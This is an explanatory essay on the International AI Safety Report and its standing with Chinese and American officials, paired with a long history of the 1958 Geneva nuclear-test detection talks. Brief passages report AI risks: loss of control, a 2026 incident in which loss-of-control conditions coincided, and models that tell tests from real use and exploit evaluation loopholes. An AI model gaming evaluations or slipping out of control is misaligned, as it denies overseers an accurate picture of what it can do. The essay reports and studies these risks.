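# The International AI Safety Report and its standing with Chinese and American officials

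## What the Report is and what standing means

The International AI Safety Report (the Report) is a recurring scientific assessment of what advanced artificial intelligence can do, what risks it brings, and how people can manage them. The British government commissioned it in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, has chaired it from the start. Roughly a hundred people contribute to each full edition. Governments do not write it, but about thirty have nominated experts to advise on its drafts. China has done so for every edition, while the United States did so at first but is not listed among the nominating governments in the latest one.

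The idea for the Report dates from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) records that 29 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed there to support an independent, international report on the capabilities and risks of "frontier" AI, meaning the most advanced models. Bengio and the writers were to summarise the best existing research and point out where more was needed, without producing new material or recommending any policy or regulation. Excluding recommendations probably made the agreement easier to reach, since governments that disagree about how to regulate AI can still share a review of the literature.

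Britain also supplies the secretariat and will continue to do so until the participating countries agree on a long-term international home, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). In February 2025, the government added Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish translations of that edition's executive summary.

### Editions and updates

| Date | Publication | Subject and occasion |
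|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Interim edition | A first synthesis by 75 experts, for the Seoul summit |
| 29 January 2025 | First full edition | Capabilities, risks and risk management, by 96 experts, for the Paris summit |
| October 2025 | First Key Update | New capabilities and what they imply for several risks |
| 25 November 2025 | Second Key Update | Technical safeguards and risk management |
| 3 February 2026 | Second full edition | Risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, by more than 100 experts, for the summit in India |

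The series took its present name with the first full edition. Bengio (2024) called the interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, only the beginning of a journey and asked for criticism. The later editions kept the interim version's main categories of risk.

The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) was out of date in one respect before it appeared. Its writers stopped work on 5 December 2024. In the weeks before publication, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, shared early test results for a model called o3, and Bengio had to add a note about them. Many experts, including Bengio, had until recently thought that o3's breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning was out of reach.

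The Key Updates address this problem. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) wrote in *First Key Update* that AI moves too quickly for a single yearly publication, and that significant changes sometimes come within weeks. Over the preceding year, for example, the software and reasoning tasks that leading systems could complete in half of their attempts had grown from those that take a person 18 minutes to those that take more than two hours. A month later, *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) covered safeguards. The Australian Government's web page *Second key update* (2025), which officials revised in June 2026, still counted only two such updates. By then, the office of the International AI Safety Report (2026) had released the second full edition, in time for the AI Impact Summit in India in February.

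### Three questions and three kinds of risk

The Report covers general-purpose AI, which means AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. This includes the models behind chatbots and also agents, which are systems that plan and act towards a goal with little or no human oversight. A program that only recognises faces is not general-purpose AI.

Each full edition covers what such AI can do, what risks it poses and how people can manage them. In January 2025, Bengio and the writing group wrote that capabilities had risen fast, mostly because developers kept putting more resources into training. The computing power used to train the leading models was growing about fourfold a year, and the volume of training data about two and a half times. Experts disagreed on whether progress over even the coming months would be slow, rapid or extremely rapid.

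The Report found that methods for assessing and reducing risks existed but all had limitations, and that techniques for explaining why a model produced a particular output remained very weak. Some decisions are also hard to undo. For example, once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, nobody can recall all the copies.

The International AI Safety Report gives the most space to risks, nearly a hundred pages in the 2025 edition, and sorts them by how the harm comes about.

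Malicious use covers deliberate harm, such as fraud, cyberattacks, manipulation of public opinion, and the use of biological or chemical weapons. In experiments described in the 2025 edition, one general-purpose system sometimes did better than human experts with internet access at drawing up plans for producing biological weapons. One AI company raised its biological risk rating for its best model from "low" to "medium". Bengio and the writers added that a real attempt would still take substantial further resources and expertise, and that a full assessment is difficult because much of the relevant research is classified. This is an awkward gap in a document meant to inform rival governments, because each may hold evidence that it will not share.

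Malfunctions are harms that nobody intends, such as a chatbot giving false medical advice or a system treating some groups of people worse than others. The most contested risk in this category is loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. In January 2025 there was broad consensus that existing systems lacked the capabilities for this, while opinions on whether it would happen in the next several years ranged from implausible to likely. But in September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations body of 40 experts, found that the main conditions for loss of control had coincided that summer in a real incident (*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026).

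Systemic risks arise from the widespread use of AI and can occur even when no single model is at fault. Job losses are one example. The Report also finds a systemic risk in the concentration of general-purpose AI research and development in a few Western countries and China, on which much of the world may come to depend. This concentration is due in significant part to the high price of computing power. The Report could therefore persuade most of the governments that nominate experts to it and still have little influence over how companies build the most advanced systems, unless officials in Washington and Beijing also take it seriously.

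For the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) kept the three categories but narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, partly because the UN body was expected to take the broader view. They kept cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, the subjects on which two rival governments would most likely need common facts in an emergency. The edition also reported a new finding that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers could miss a dangerous capability before release. If tests are unreliable, it becomes harder for everyone to agree on what a system can do.

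The Report gives no policy advice. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) requires the writers to stay neutral on policy, state clearly where experts agree, and explain where and why they differ. Bengio and the writers do describe a trade-off that each government has to weigh for itself, which they call the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early, on limited evidence, may adopt ineffective or unnecessary measures, while one that waits for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared for harm or be too late to prevent it.

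### A scale of standing

The Report makes no recommendations that a government could comply with or defy, so its influence on a government shows in smaller signs. "Standing" here means how far a government treats the Report as something it must take into account. The signs are five things a government may do, listed in rough order of commitment.

1. It may nominate an expert to the Expert Advisory Panel, the body that advises Bengio on the Report's content.
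2. It may comment on drafts, through that expert.
3. It may back the Report, which means letting its name appear among the supporters.
4. It may cite the findings in its own laws, policy papers or speeches.
5. It may act on the findings, for example by changing a rule, a budget, a testing programme or a negotiating position.

The first two steps require little of a government. Its nominee gives technical feedback, and Bengio has the final word on the text. Many nominees are academics, and a professor's comments on a draft are weak evidence of a ministry's views. According to the membership list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, panel members also have the task of promoting the findings in their own countries. A nominee who lectures on the Report at home is therefore doing part of that job, and the lecture does not count as a citation by the government.

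A government that backs the Report has agreed to be listed as a supporter, but may reject any particular finding. In May 2024 the UK government announced the interim edition as research "supported by over 30 nations". That edition carries a disclaimer, which Bengio repeated in 2025, that the text does not represent the views of any government that supported its development. Some governments have gone further than being listed. A British minister has signed a foreword to every edition, alongside a minister from the country that hosted or co-hosted the summit where it appeared: South Korea in 2024, France in 2025 and India in 2026. No Chinese or American minister has signed one. Australia's government publishes the Second Key Update on its own website, which falls somewhere between backing the Report and citing it.

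A country that nominates an expert for one edition may not do so for the next. In July 2025 the membership list still named a lawyer from the US Commerce Department as the American nominee. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), published seven months later, reports that 29 nations nominated experts. The 2025 edition listed 30, including the United States, which was the country missing in 2026. A missing nominee does not always mean that a country has withdrawn, however. The July 2025 list showed no nominee for Australia or the Philippines, but both had nominees again by February 2026.

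Governments can also skip steps. An official might cite a finding from an edition that the government never backed, or a ministry might act on the same research without having read the Report. The fifth step is the hardest to establish because the Report summarises studies that are mostly available elsewhere, so a new rule on biological risk, for example, could be based on those studies alone. Better evidence of the Report's influence would be an official document or a statement by an official that gives the Report as a reason for the rule.

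### Why 1958 is the comparison

A government's willingness to cite the findings and act on them would matter most in a crisis between China and the United States. Rival powers have turned to shared science before. In July and August 1958, Western and Eastern scientists met in Geneva at the Conference of Experts to study how to detect nuclear tests. Their governments were considering a ban on testing, and neither side wanted to be bound by a ban that the other could break in secret. Whether monitors could catch a violation was a technical question that scientists could work on before the diplomats had agreed on anything else. The scientists recommended a network of monitoring posts and inspections, and negotiations on a ban opened that autumn. AI raises similar technical questions, such as how anyone outside a company could tell that a system was slipping out of control, and experts whom the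 Chinese and American governments nominated have already commented on the same drafts about them.

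## 1958 to 1963: the Geneva detection study and the test-ban talks

### An invitation by letter

The Conference of Experts was an attempt to get around a long deadlock. From 1946, American negotiators argued that an arms agreement was worthless without adequate controls, while Soviet negotiators wanted to ban nuclear weapons first. In 1957, diplomats from both sides suggested a halt to nuclear testing as a smaller first step, and the Americans proposed that scientists work out how to monitor it. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, rejected the proposal as a delaying tactic and argued that technical experts could not solve political problems (Barth, *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, 1998).

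President Dwight Eisenhower tried again in a letter of 28 April 1958. He wrote that a political agreement could begin to operate very shortly after ratification if scientists settled the practical matters beforehand. This time Khrushchev accepted. For *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (1966), Jacobson and Stein interviewed Eisenhower and most of the American scientists involved, but they could only guess at Soviet motives. Khrushchev may have wanted to learn how much control the West would demand, or he may have hoped for a temporary halt to testing that would let Soviet weapons designers catch up.

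In further letters, the Soviet and American governments settled the place, the opening date of 1 July and equal representation for East and West. They still disagreed about what an agreement among the scientists would mean: the Soviet government insisted that it would commit everyone to stop testing, and the American government insisted that it would not.

The US government had not yet decided whether it wanted a test ban. According to records the State Department later published, a working group set up after a National Security Council meeting in January 1958 could not agree on whether a halt to testing would leave the United States better or worse off militarily. In April the physicist Hans Bethe brought the Council a fifteen-page report, half of it on detecting tests. The Council discussed the military balance for about forty minutes and detection for about five.

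### The two delegations

The Western side sent a single team from the United States, Britain, France and Canada. Its chairman, James Fisk, was a physicist and a vice-president of Bell Telephone Laboratories, and colleagues regarded him as neutral on a test ban. The other two American members were Robert Bacher, who mildly favoured a ban, and Ernest Lawrence, who opposed it. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, had first proposed Edward Teller, a physicist who campaigned for continued testing, but met strong resistance and proposed Lawrence instead. Lawrence fell seriously ill during the conference.

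The geophysicist Yevgeni Fedorov led the Soviet delegation, which included Nikolai Semenov, a Nobel laureate, the physicist Igor Tamm, the seismologist Mikhail Sadovsky and Semyon Tsarapkin, one of Moscow's leading diplomats. Tsarapkin never spoke in the formal sessions, but Jacobson and Stein report that everyone there could see his crucial role in setting the Eastern position. Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania also sent delegations. Herbert Scoville, an adviser to the Western team, wrote in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* that he thought the Soviets had written these three delegations' papers.

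The American team included no diplomat, and its three advisers from the State Department were junior. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told reporters that the experts would treat the work as purely technical and need no political guidance. Washington expected the same independence from allied scientists, who were to serve "as individual experts and not as government representatives", in the words of the State Department's *158. Memorandum of Conversation*. But the British government urged its scientists to do all they could to help reach an agreement.

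One of the few political instructions to the American experts concerned China. Dulles wanted any control system to eventually include the Chinese mainland, partly because the Soviet Union might otherwise test there in secret. But the United States did not recognise the government in Beijing, so the experts could not mention China and had to ask for a "worldwide" system instead.

The biggest gap in the instructions was how much risk to accept. No affordable network could detect every explosion, so somebody had to decide how large an undetected explosion the United States could tolerate. Several scientists urged the administration to name a figure, but it never did. Dulles suggested that the experts might accept a system with a 75 per cent chance of detecting an evasion. While the Soviet scientists could consult Tsarapkin, Fisk and the other Americans had to settle this question of national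 security among themselves, and many of them believed they were only doing science.

### Sound, debris and radio signals

The delegations spent the first two days of the conference arguing over the agenda. The Soviet delegation wanted a promise that testing would stop if the conference succeeded. After the Western team refused, the Soviets asked for a day's delay, evidently to consult Moscow, and then dropped the demand. Technical work began on 4 July.

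The scientists first considered detecting explosions by sound. An explosion in the air sends out a pressure wave, and they agreed that enough listening posts could measure and locate an explosion of one kiloton, the energy of a thousand tonnes of TNT, up to an altitude of 30 or perhaps 50 kilometres. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons. Sound carries much further in the ocean, where instruments could pick up even small explosions 10,000 kilometres away. But meteors and volcanoes can produce similar waves, and the method does not work for underground explosions.

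Radioactive debris was the only conclusive evidence that an explosion was nuclear. Ground posts 2,000 to 3,000 kilometres apart could detect fallout from a one-kiloton explosion in the lower atmosphere, but only after 5 to 20 days and with considerable uncertainty about its origin. An aircraft sent to roughly the right area could collect a better sample within 2 to 5 days.

The dispute over aircraft caused weeks of delay. Soviet scientists argued that ground posts were sufficient, which Scoville attributed to fear of aerial spying. They eventually accepted flights over national territory, provided each country used its own aircraft, followed routes set in advance and carried foreign observers. This was the only wording the Western scientists sent to Washington for approval.

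An explosion at or above the surface also releases gamma rays, which produce a radio pulse. Receivers can pick up the pulse at great range, but beyond about 1,000 kilometres it is hard to distinguish from lightning. The Soviets had a theory of how machines could tell the two apart, but they had no data. The Americans objected that a tester could suppress the pulse by shielding the explosion. When one American cited an example of successful shielding, the Soviets asked how much earth had covered the device, and he had to admit that it was 75 feet underground. Scoville thought that the Soviets never fully accepted after that exchange that shielding was possible.

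The Americans generally argued from measurements and the Soviets from simplified theory. Semenov once said that some experimental evidence must be wrong because it conflicted with his theories. But when the Soviets proposed long ranges for detecting sound waves, three Western scientists worked overnight on more than 200 observations of real tests and showed that practical ranges were much shorter. This persuaded the Soviets, who accepted the Western draft with minor changes.

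Both governments kept the performance of their own detection networks secret, so the scientists never had all the relevant facts. Fedorov once tried to show how good Soviet detection was by giving the times of 32 American explosions in the Pacific that summer. Washington had announced only 14. The Americans had attempted 32, but two had failed. Jacobson and Stein suggest that Soviet ships may have been listening to the American task force's communications.

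### Why small underground explosions looked like earthquakes

When nothing escapes from a deep underground explosion, distant instruments can detect only its seismic waves, the tremors that travel through rock, which earthquakes also produce. American seismologists told the two apart mainly by "first motion", the direction the ground moves when the wave arrives. An explosion pushes rock outward on all sides, while in an earthquake the ground usually moves outward in some directions and inward in others. A clear inward movement at any station therefore shows that the event was an earthquake.

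The test is less reliable for identifying explosions, because an earthquake can also register as an outward push at every station if no station is where the ground moved inward. The experts therefore wanted strong signals from at least five well-placed stations. The CIA's *Winnowing Wheat from Chaff* explains that signals from small events are too weak to read against the earth's constant background trembling. *304. Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* reports that the American network of the time could detect underground explosions of 10 kilotons or more almost without fail, but could not identify them as nuclear.

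The experts had evidence from only one underground nuclear explosion, a 1.7-kiloton device called Rainier that the United States had set off beneath the Nevada desert in September 1957. A number of seismological stations within about 1,000 kilometres recorded it, as did two further away, the more distant in Alaska. It is debatable whether anyone in Alaska would have noticed the signal without advance notice of the test. Jacobson and Stein found that the conference's conclusions on seismic detection were considerably more optimistic than the Americans' original presentation, though still consistent with Rainier. Consistency with Rainier was a weak constraint because many different curves can fit a single measurement.

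### The Geneva system

The scientists then had to combine the four methods into one network. Fedorov proposed 100 to 110 posts, spaced mainly for detecting sound waves and supplemented by existing seismic stations. The Western team would not rely on stations run entirely by the country under suspicion, because someone could switch a few wires and make an outward movement look like an inward one. Two Americans, Harold Brown and Richard Latter, calculated that identifying 90 per cent of one-kiloton underground explosions by first motion at five stations would require about 650 posts. Fedorov made clear that Moscow would not accept that many.

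On 5 August the British physicist William Penney presented a plan between the two, designed around five kilotons.

| Plan | Posts | What it could identify underground |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet | 100 to 110 | By Western estimates, 5% of one-kiloton explosions, 50% at five kilotons, 90% at 20 kilotons |
| First Western calculation | About 650 | 90% of one-kiloton explosions |
| Penney's plan, later the Geneva system | About 170 on land, plus ships | About 90% of continental earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion, but only a small percentage at one kiloton |

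Fisk suggested a report that would list all three plans with their strengths and weaknesses and leave the choice to governments. Fedorov would agree only to a report with a single plan. Over the next six days Fisk tried hard to find out from Washington whether the risk in Penney's plan was acceptable, but got no assurance that it was. On 11 August the two sides agreed on Penney's plan anyway.

The experts recommended 160 to 170 posts on land and about 10 on ships. The N.Z. Press Association's *Geneva Report*, a summary from September 1958, lists 37 land posts in Asia, 24 in North America, 16 each in South America and Africa, 7 in Australia, 6 in Europe, 4 in Antarctica and 60 on islands. Posts in earthquake regions would be about 1,000 kilometres apart. Each post might need about 30 specialists, or roughly 5,000 across the land network, plus supporting staff. Scoville expected 15 to 20 posts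 on Soviet soil.

Even this network would leave between 20 and 100 events a year, each at least as strong as a five-kiloton explosion, that nobody could distinguish from an explosion by seismic signals alone. The experts wrote that the international control body "can send an inspection group to the site" of such an event. Seismographs would locate it to within about five miles, so inspectors would have to search some 200 square kilometres for fresh tunnels, abandoned equipment or signs of traffic. Conclusive proof might require drilling hundreds of feet. After the Rainier test, investigators who knew exactly where the device had gone off still took more than two months to find radioactive material.

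A reader could take the word "can" to mean either a right to inspect every unidentified event or only a power that the control body might use if governments let it. The Western scientists had at first wanted fixed criteria that would trigger an inspection automatically, but Soviet objections and a shortage of time and data kept them from working out the details. Fedorov had suggested that one or two foreign controllers at each post would be enough, but the Western scientists ruled that subject out as political.

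The experts ended their meeting on 21 August by declaring that "a workable and effective control system" was technically feasible, "with certain capabilities and limitations". Most people probably noticed the first phrase more than the second. The next day Eisenhower offered to negotiate a ban on the basis of the experts' report and to suspend American tests for a year from the start of talks, provided the Soviet Union did not resume testing. The State Department had wanted this, but the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission believed that a test ban on its own would endanger the country. The one-year limit was partly a concession to them.

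Moscow also treated the study as a basis for further work. On 28 August the Soviet and American representatives sent the experts' findings to the United Nations in almost identical letters, which are printed in the UN's *Rapport de la Conférence d'experts* (1958). A later Soviet proposal, in the State Department's *398. Telegram Supnu 121 From Geneva*, would have based the control organisation on the methods that the experts had recommended. Within weeks, both governments were citing the study and acting on it, which amounts to high standing by the measure used for the Report.

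### How a threshold creates suspects

The argument over the next five years was mainly about how many earthquakes a year would look suspicious. American estimates for the Soviet Union illustrate why the numbers changed so easily.

A hypothetical treaty bans underground explosions of two kilotons or more. In tuff, a volcanic rock, a two-kiloton explosion produces a tremor of about magnitude 4.0, and a 19-kiloton explosion produces one of about 4.75. American scientists at first believed that the Soviet Union had about 600 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.0 and about 100 above 4.75. Only shallow earthquakes are relevant because nobody can set off a bomb at the depth of a deep one. For simplicity, this example assumes that the network identifies every event above a certain size and none below it.

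If the network can identify tremors from two kilotons upwards, no earthquake in the range covered by the treaty is suspect. If the limit rises to 19 kilotons, every earthquake between the two sizes becomes suspect:

600 − 100 = 500 a year.

By 1962 the Americans had better data. Their earlier figures extrapolated from records made in 1932 and 1936, and the new estimates were 170 earthquakes above magnitude 4.0 and 40 above 4.75. The same rise in the limit now gave

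170 − 40 = 130 a year.

The number of suspicious seismic events had fallen by nearly three-quarters without any change in the treaty or the instruments. These figures are upper limits, because a real network has no sharp cutoff and the Geneva system would have identified some of the smaller earthquakes. Still, if an official had asked honest scientists how many inspections to demand, the answers could have differed severalfold within a few years.

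### Hardtack II and the "big hole"

Diplomatic talks opened in Geneva on 31 October 1958. In the weeks before, the United States had finished Operation Hardtack II, a series of 37 weapons and safety tests. Seven took place underground, and five of those produced significant seismic waves. Time's *The Atom* pointed out that, until then, the American estimate of what seismic stations could detect had rested on one explosion.

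In early January 1959 American negotiators reported from a preliminary analysis that an explosion of a given yield shook the ground less than the experts had assumed. It therefore matched smaller earthquakes, which are far more common. In 1958 the experts had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year worldwide were stronger than a one-kiloton explosion. American seismologists now put the figure at 25,000.

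The Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider the new data. They had reason to be wary, since the other side was reopening a settled agreement with evidence that only it had. The negotiators also had to deal with the subjects that the scientists had set aside. In February 1959 Tsarapkin, by then the chief Soviet negotiator, objected to international staffing even for posts in non-nuclear countries such as India, Sweden and Mexico, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Deadlock at Geneva*.

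A second setback came from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. At Teller's suggestion, its scientists had worked out how a country might hide an underground explosion by setting it off in a very large cavity, a method called the "big hole". In an ordinary underground test, much of the energy melts and deforms the surrounding rock, which generates strong seismic waves. In a big enough cavity, most of it raises the pressure of the gas inside instead, as the National Academies' *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) explains. The RAND theory predicted that this could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300, so a 300-kiloton explosion, twenty times the size of the Hiroshima bomb, might look like a one-kiloton explosion.

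At the Conference of Experts, Bethe had presented a paper intended to prove that nobody could muffle an explosion in this way. A year later he defended the RAND theory to the Soviets, although he supported a test ban and could see that the theory would hurt the case for one. The theory left open whether anyone could dig such a cavity in secret. The calculation also went far beyond the experimental evidence, and more than fifty years later the National Academies still described the data on muffled nuclear explosions as very sparse.

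The White House science adviser asked a panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner to look for ways to recover the lost capability. The panel concluded in 1959 that better instruments could restore much of it and called for a large programme of basic research. Seismology had been a small academic field until then. In the early 1960s the Defense Department raised government funding for it more than thirtyfold, according to Barth.

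### The experts divide

In November 1959 the Soviet government finally sent its seismologists to discuss the new data. Fisk and Fedorov again led their sides in Technical Working Group 2. The American scientists had instructions to update the 1958 estimates. Fedorov wanted to keep those estimates because they were the technical basis for the treaty his government was seeking, and he treated the 1958 text almost as a legal document.

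The two sides argued first about instruments. The Americans had recorded Hardtack II with the Benioff seismograph, which they considered the best available. Soviet scientists replied that it did not meet the 1958 specifications, so its readings had no bearing on the Geneva system. Fisk answered that no existing seismograph met them, including the Soviet ones. The Soviets also maintained that testing in a big hole would have almost no effect on the signal, and Sadovsky suggested that it might even strengthen it.

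The main dispute was over which measurements to count. The Soviet seismologist Yurii Riznichenko excluded readings from stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres away, where he considered magnitudes unreliable, and from two Californian stations with unusually low values. Carl Romney, an American seismologist, insisted on using all the data. For the 22-kiloton Blanca test, the American average was magnitude 4.8 and the Soviet average was 5.1.

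Each side then fitted a line through its points to relate the magnitude *M* of the tremor to the yield *Y* in kilotons:

- American: *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*
- Soviet: *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

At one kiloton the logarithm is zero, so the American line gives a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviet line 4.2. The lines meet at about 45 kilotons. The two sides came close to agreeing about large explosions, which were easy to detect anyway, and disagreed most about the small ones on which the treaty depended. In the early estimates for the Soviet Union above, a step of three-quarters of a magnitude changed the number of earthquakes sixfold, so the gap at one kiloton changes it by a factor of between three and four. The American count of earthquakes stronger than a one-kiloton explosion was 25,000 a year, and the first Soviet count was 7,400. The gap between the lines could explain most of this difference.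 The final Soviet count was 3,000.

The meetings grew personal. The American statistician John Tukey said that almost any other statistician would look "in a very peculiar way" at someone who followed the Soviet procedure. Fedorov complained that the discussion of magnitudes was "boiling down to horse-trading". The group broke up in December without agreement and handed its unresolved problems back to the diplomats.

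### Inspection quotas and the treaty of 1963

A quota would allow each side a fixed number of inspections a year, whatever the seismographs recorded. Its appeal was that politicians could negotiate a number even if the experts could not agree which tremors were suspicious, but it did not settle how much cheating a given number would deter. The quota was still among the open issues in August 1960, according to the *Briefing Paper for the President's Press Conference* (1960).

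Relations soured before the negotiators could reach an agreement. The Soviet Union carried out a large series of tests in the autumn of 1961. Time's *Foreign Relations Ho Hum* reported that by the 341st session of the talks, Tsarapkin was offering a four-paragraph treaty with no provision for inspection. The conference ended in January 1962, and a subcommittee of a new eighteen-member disarmament body took over its work.

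Eight non-aligned countries in that body tried to revive the scientific approach. In April 1962 they proposed a commission of highly qualified scientists to study and report on suspicious events. Under their memorandum, a government "could invite" the commission to visit a site. An earlier draft had stated the duty to accept inspections more clearly, but the Indian ambassador, Arthur Lall, had insisted on vaguer wording. The Soviet Union accepted the memorandum as a basis for negotiation and took it to make inspections voluntary, while the Americans took it to make them compulsory. The eight refused to say which reading was right, partly because they feared a clear answer would break up their compromise.

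Meanwhile, research was making detection look easier. Besides finding fewer Soviet earthquakes, American scientists learned that a seismograph in a deep hole was five to ten times as sensitive as one on the surface. In May 1962 instruments in the United States recorded a French underground test in the Sahara of about 30 to 50 kilotons. Some results made detection look harder. For example, an explosion in loose sediment gave a signal about seven times weaker than the same explosion in tuff. Jacobson and Stein conclude that, on balance, identification looked somewhat easier by 1962 than most American scientists had believed in 1958, and certainly easier than they had believed since early 1959.

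President John Kennedy's administration responded in August 1962 with two draft treaties. The first would ban all tests and rely on seismic stations run by each country under international supervision. This was a notable concession, but the treaty still required some inspections on Soviet territory. The second would ban tests only in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The United States could detect most such tests from outside the Soviet Union, so this treaty needed no posts or inspections there.

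After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the two governments came close on the number of inspections. *Tim Brac Writes On Test Ban Treaties* (Brac, 1984) reports that the Soviet Union offered up to three a year and that the United States, which had started at 10 to 20, came down to seven. Seven inspections would have covered about 4 per cent of the 170 shallow Soviet earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.0, and three would have covered under 2 per cent. Seismographs alone could have ruled out many of the others as explosions, and a government that meant to cheat would not have known which event the inspectors would pick. Even so, a seismologist probably could not have shown that seven inspections were safe and three were not.

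They did not close the gap. On 5 August 1963 the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers signed a treaty in Moscow that banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It was the most important formal arms treaty the Cold War rivals had yet concluded, and it ended most of the radioactive fallout that had alarmed the public. It did not cover underground tests, which had taken up most of the scientists' effort.

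### What the study achieved

Supporters of the 1958 conference could point out that it quickly unblocked the diplomacy. That October, Eugene Rabinowitch, editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, hoped that scientists of every country would "find a common language" once a problem was put in scientific terms. Scoville was impressed that the Soviets had conceded the principle of inspection, flights with foreign observers and more than a dozen control posts on their soil. He noted that several Western colleagues had arrived suspecting a plan to cheat and had changed their minds. He wrote before the quarrels of 1959, however, and the Soviet negotiators later withdrew much of what their scientists had conceded.

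The case against the conference is that it presented political choices as technical findings. Jacobson and Stein describe it as the first time scientists had been given an independent negotiating task of this kind, and consider it important to the diplomacy that followed. But they also show that the choice of a threshold, and so of about 180 posts, was a judgement about acceptable risk that measurements could not settle. Both governments accepted the figure, and it remained the basis of the talks for three years, although it depended on a single explosion. An ordinary scientific paper can be wrong without doing much harm, but when new data undermined the conference's findings, the Soviets suspected the Americans of backing out of a deal.

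Writers have disagreed about who was to blame. The political scientist Robert Gilpin wrote in 1962 that the Soviet scientists had used specious arguments to discredit good American data. Barth, who worked from the verbatim records of the 1959 meetings, is more even-handed. He found no evidence that the Soviet scientists disbelieved what they argued, and the Americans had no instructions to disagree with them. The data were uncertain enough to support both readings. Yet every scientist's position matched his nationality, even though the Americans held very different opinions about a test ban. A more recent article, *The Seismograph as a Diplomatic Object*, treats both the 1958 and 1959 meetings as political exercises with a "scientific veneer".

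"Veneer" seems too strong for 1958. The Soviets gave up their ranges for sound waves because 200 observations contradicted them, and Bethe changed his mind about the big hole even though doing so somewhat hurt his own cause. The experts were most useful where measurements were plentiful and no government had yet committed itself to a number. By late 1959 there were more data, but both governments had treaty positions that depended on them, and the experts disagreed more. Better seismology persuaded Washington to accept nationally run stations in 1962, but it could not settle how many inspections were enough, which depended on how much each government distrusted the other.

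### A slower second attempt

In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts, in which seismologists from Eastern, Western and non-aligned countries worked out how to exchange data on seismic events. Unlike the 1958 delegations, they did not have to deliver a treaty within weeks, and they spent the next two decades running trial exchanges and fixing what failed. Their work shaped the monitoring system of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

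That system relies on 170 seismic stations, 50 primary and 120 auxiliary, which happens to be the number of land posts in the Geneva system. Other stations detect sound in the air and the oceans or sample the air for radioactive material. The treaty bans all nuclear explosions, including those underground, but has never entered into force. If it does, an inspection after a suspicious tremor will require the votes of at least 30 of the 51 governments on the treaty's executive council.

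## From 2023: how the Report is written and who represents China

The Conference of Experts needed a text that both delegations would accept, so Fedorov could block Fisk's idea of listing three plans. No country has such a veto over the International AI Safety Report. Governments nominate advisers, but Bengio chooses the writers and settles disputes over wording. The Chinese government therefore has one adviser and no vote. Most other Chinese influence on the Report comes through a few researchers whom Bengio appointed.

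### From first draft to final wording

The drafting rules date from February 2024. The UK government named the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, as one inspiration when it announced them. Bengio and the Expert Advisory Panel agreed to the rules, according to the UK government (2025). The rules applied only to the interim edition and the first full edition, and the UK government planned to review them before any further edition. In July 2025, when work on the second edition was under way, an official notice about Bengio's panel still referred readers to them.

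Under these rules, the Chair sets the scope and appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers. The second edition had 33 writers besides Bengio: two lead writers, three chapter leads and 28 others. Planning ran from February to July 2025, and the writers considered evidence published before December.

Outside specialists read the early drafts. The team then sent a consolidated draft to the Expert Advisory Panel, the senior advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. Bengio and colleagues write that they considered the feedback and incorporated it "where appropriate". The rules do not require them to publish the comments or their replies, so outsiders cannot trace a sentence to a Chinese or American objection.

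The panel should meet at least twice for each edition, with Bengio chairing. The secretariat collects the members' comments and coordinates the resulting edits. If members disagree, Bengio and the secretariat look for a consensus, and if they cannot find one, Bengio decides. Members then see a nearly final version, and any who still disagree can have their objections noted in a footnote or an appendix.

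The interim edition ends with a section headed "Differing views". Neither full edition lists such a section in its table of contents. The nominees may have come to agree more, or may have stopped asking for their objections to be recorded.

The 2026 edition also describes the panel more cautiously. The 2025 edition introduced it only as an international panel nominated by governments and three international organisations. The 2026 edition adds that the panel "provided technical feedback only" and did not endorse any particular policy or regulatory approach. This probably makes it easier for a government to keep a nominee on the panel, because the government can say its nominee only checked the science.

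### What a government does when it backs the Report

The IPCC involves governments much more closely in the last stage of its work. Its member governments approve each summary for policymakers line by line and by consensus, so a single delegation can hold up a sentence for hours. The scientists who wrote the underlying chapters attend and can reject changes that contradict those chapters. This process can weaken the wording, but a government that has approved every line cannot easily disown the text.

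The Report's rules do not provide for an approval session, a vote or a document for governments to sign. A government "signing" the Report can therefore only mean that it let its name appear in the list of countries that nominated experts, or that one of its ministers wrote a foreword.

"Backing" is also used loosely. The countries at Bletchley agreed to support the Report before it was written. The Report's office described the 2026 edition as "backed by an Expert Advisory Panel", which refers to the nominees rather than the governments that chose them. When the United States declined to back the 2026 edition, it withheld its name. China kept its name on the list, but it has not approved any of the text either.

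This arrangement let both China and the United States take part in the first two editions, because backing the Report commits a government to so little. It also let Bengio add a note about OpenAI's o3 model in the weeks before publication without waiting for 30 governments to discuss it. Two Key Updates within two months would have been hard to produce under the IPCC's procedure.

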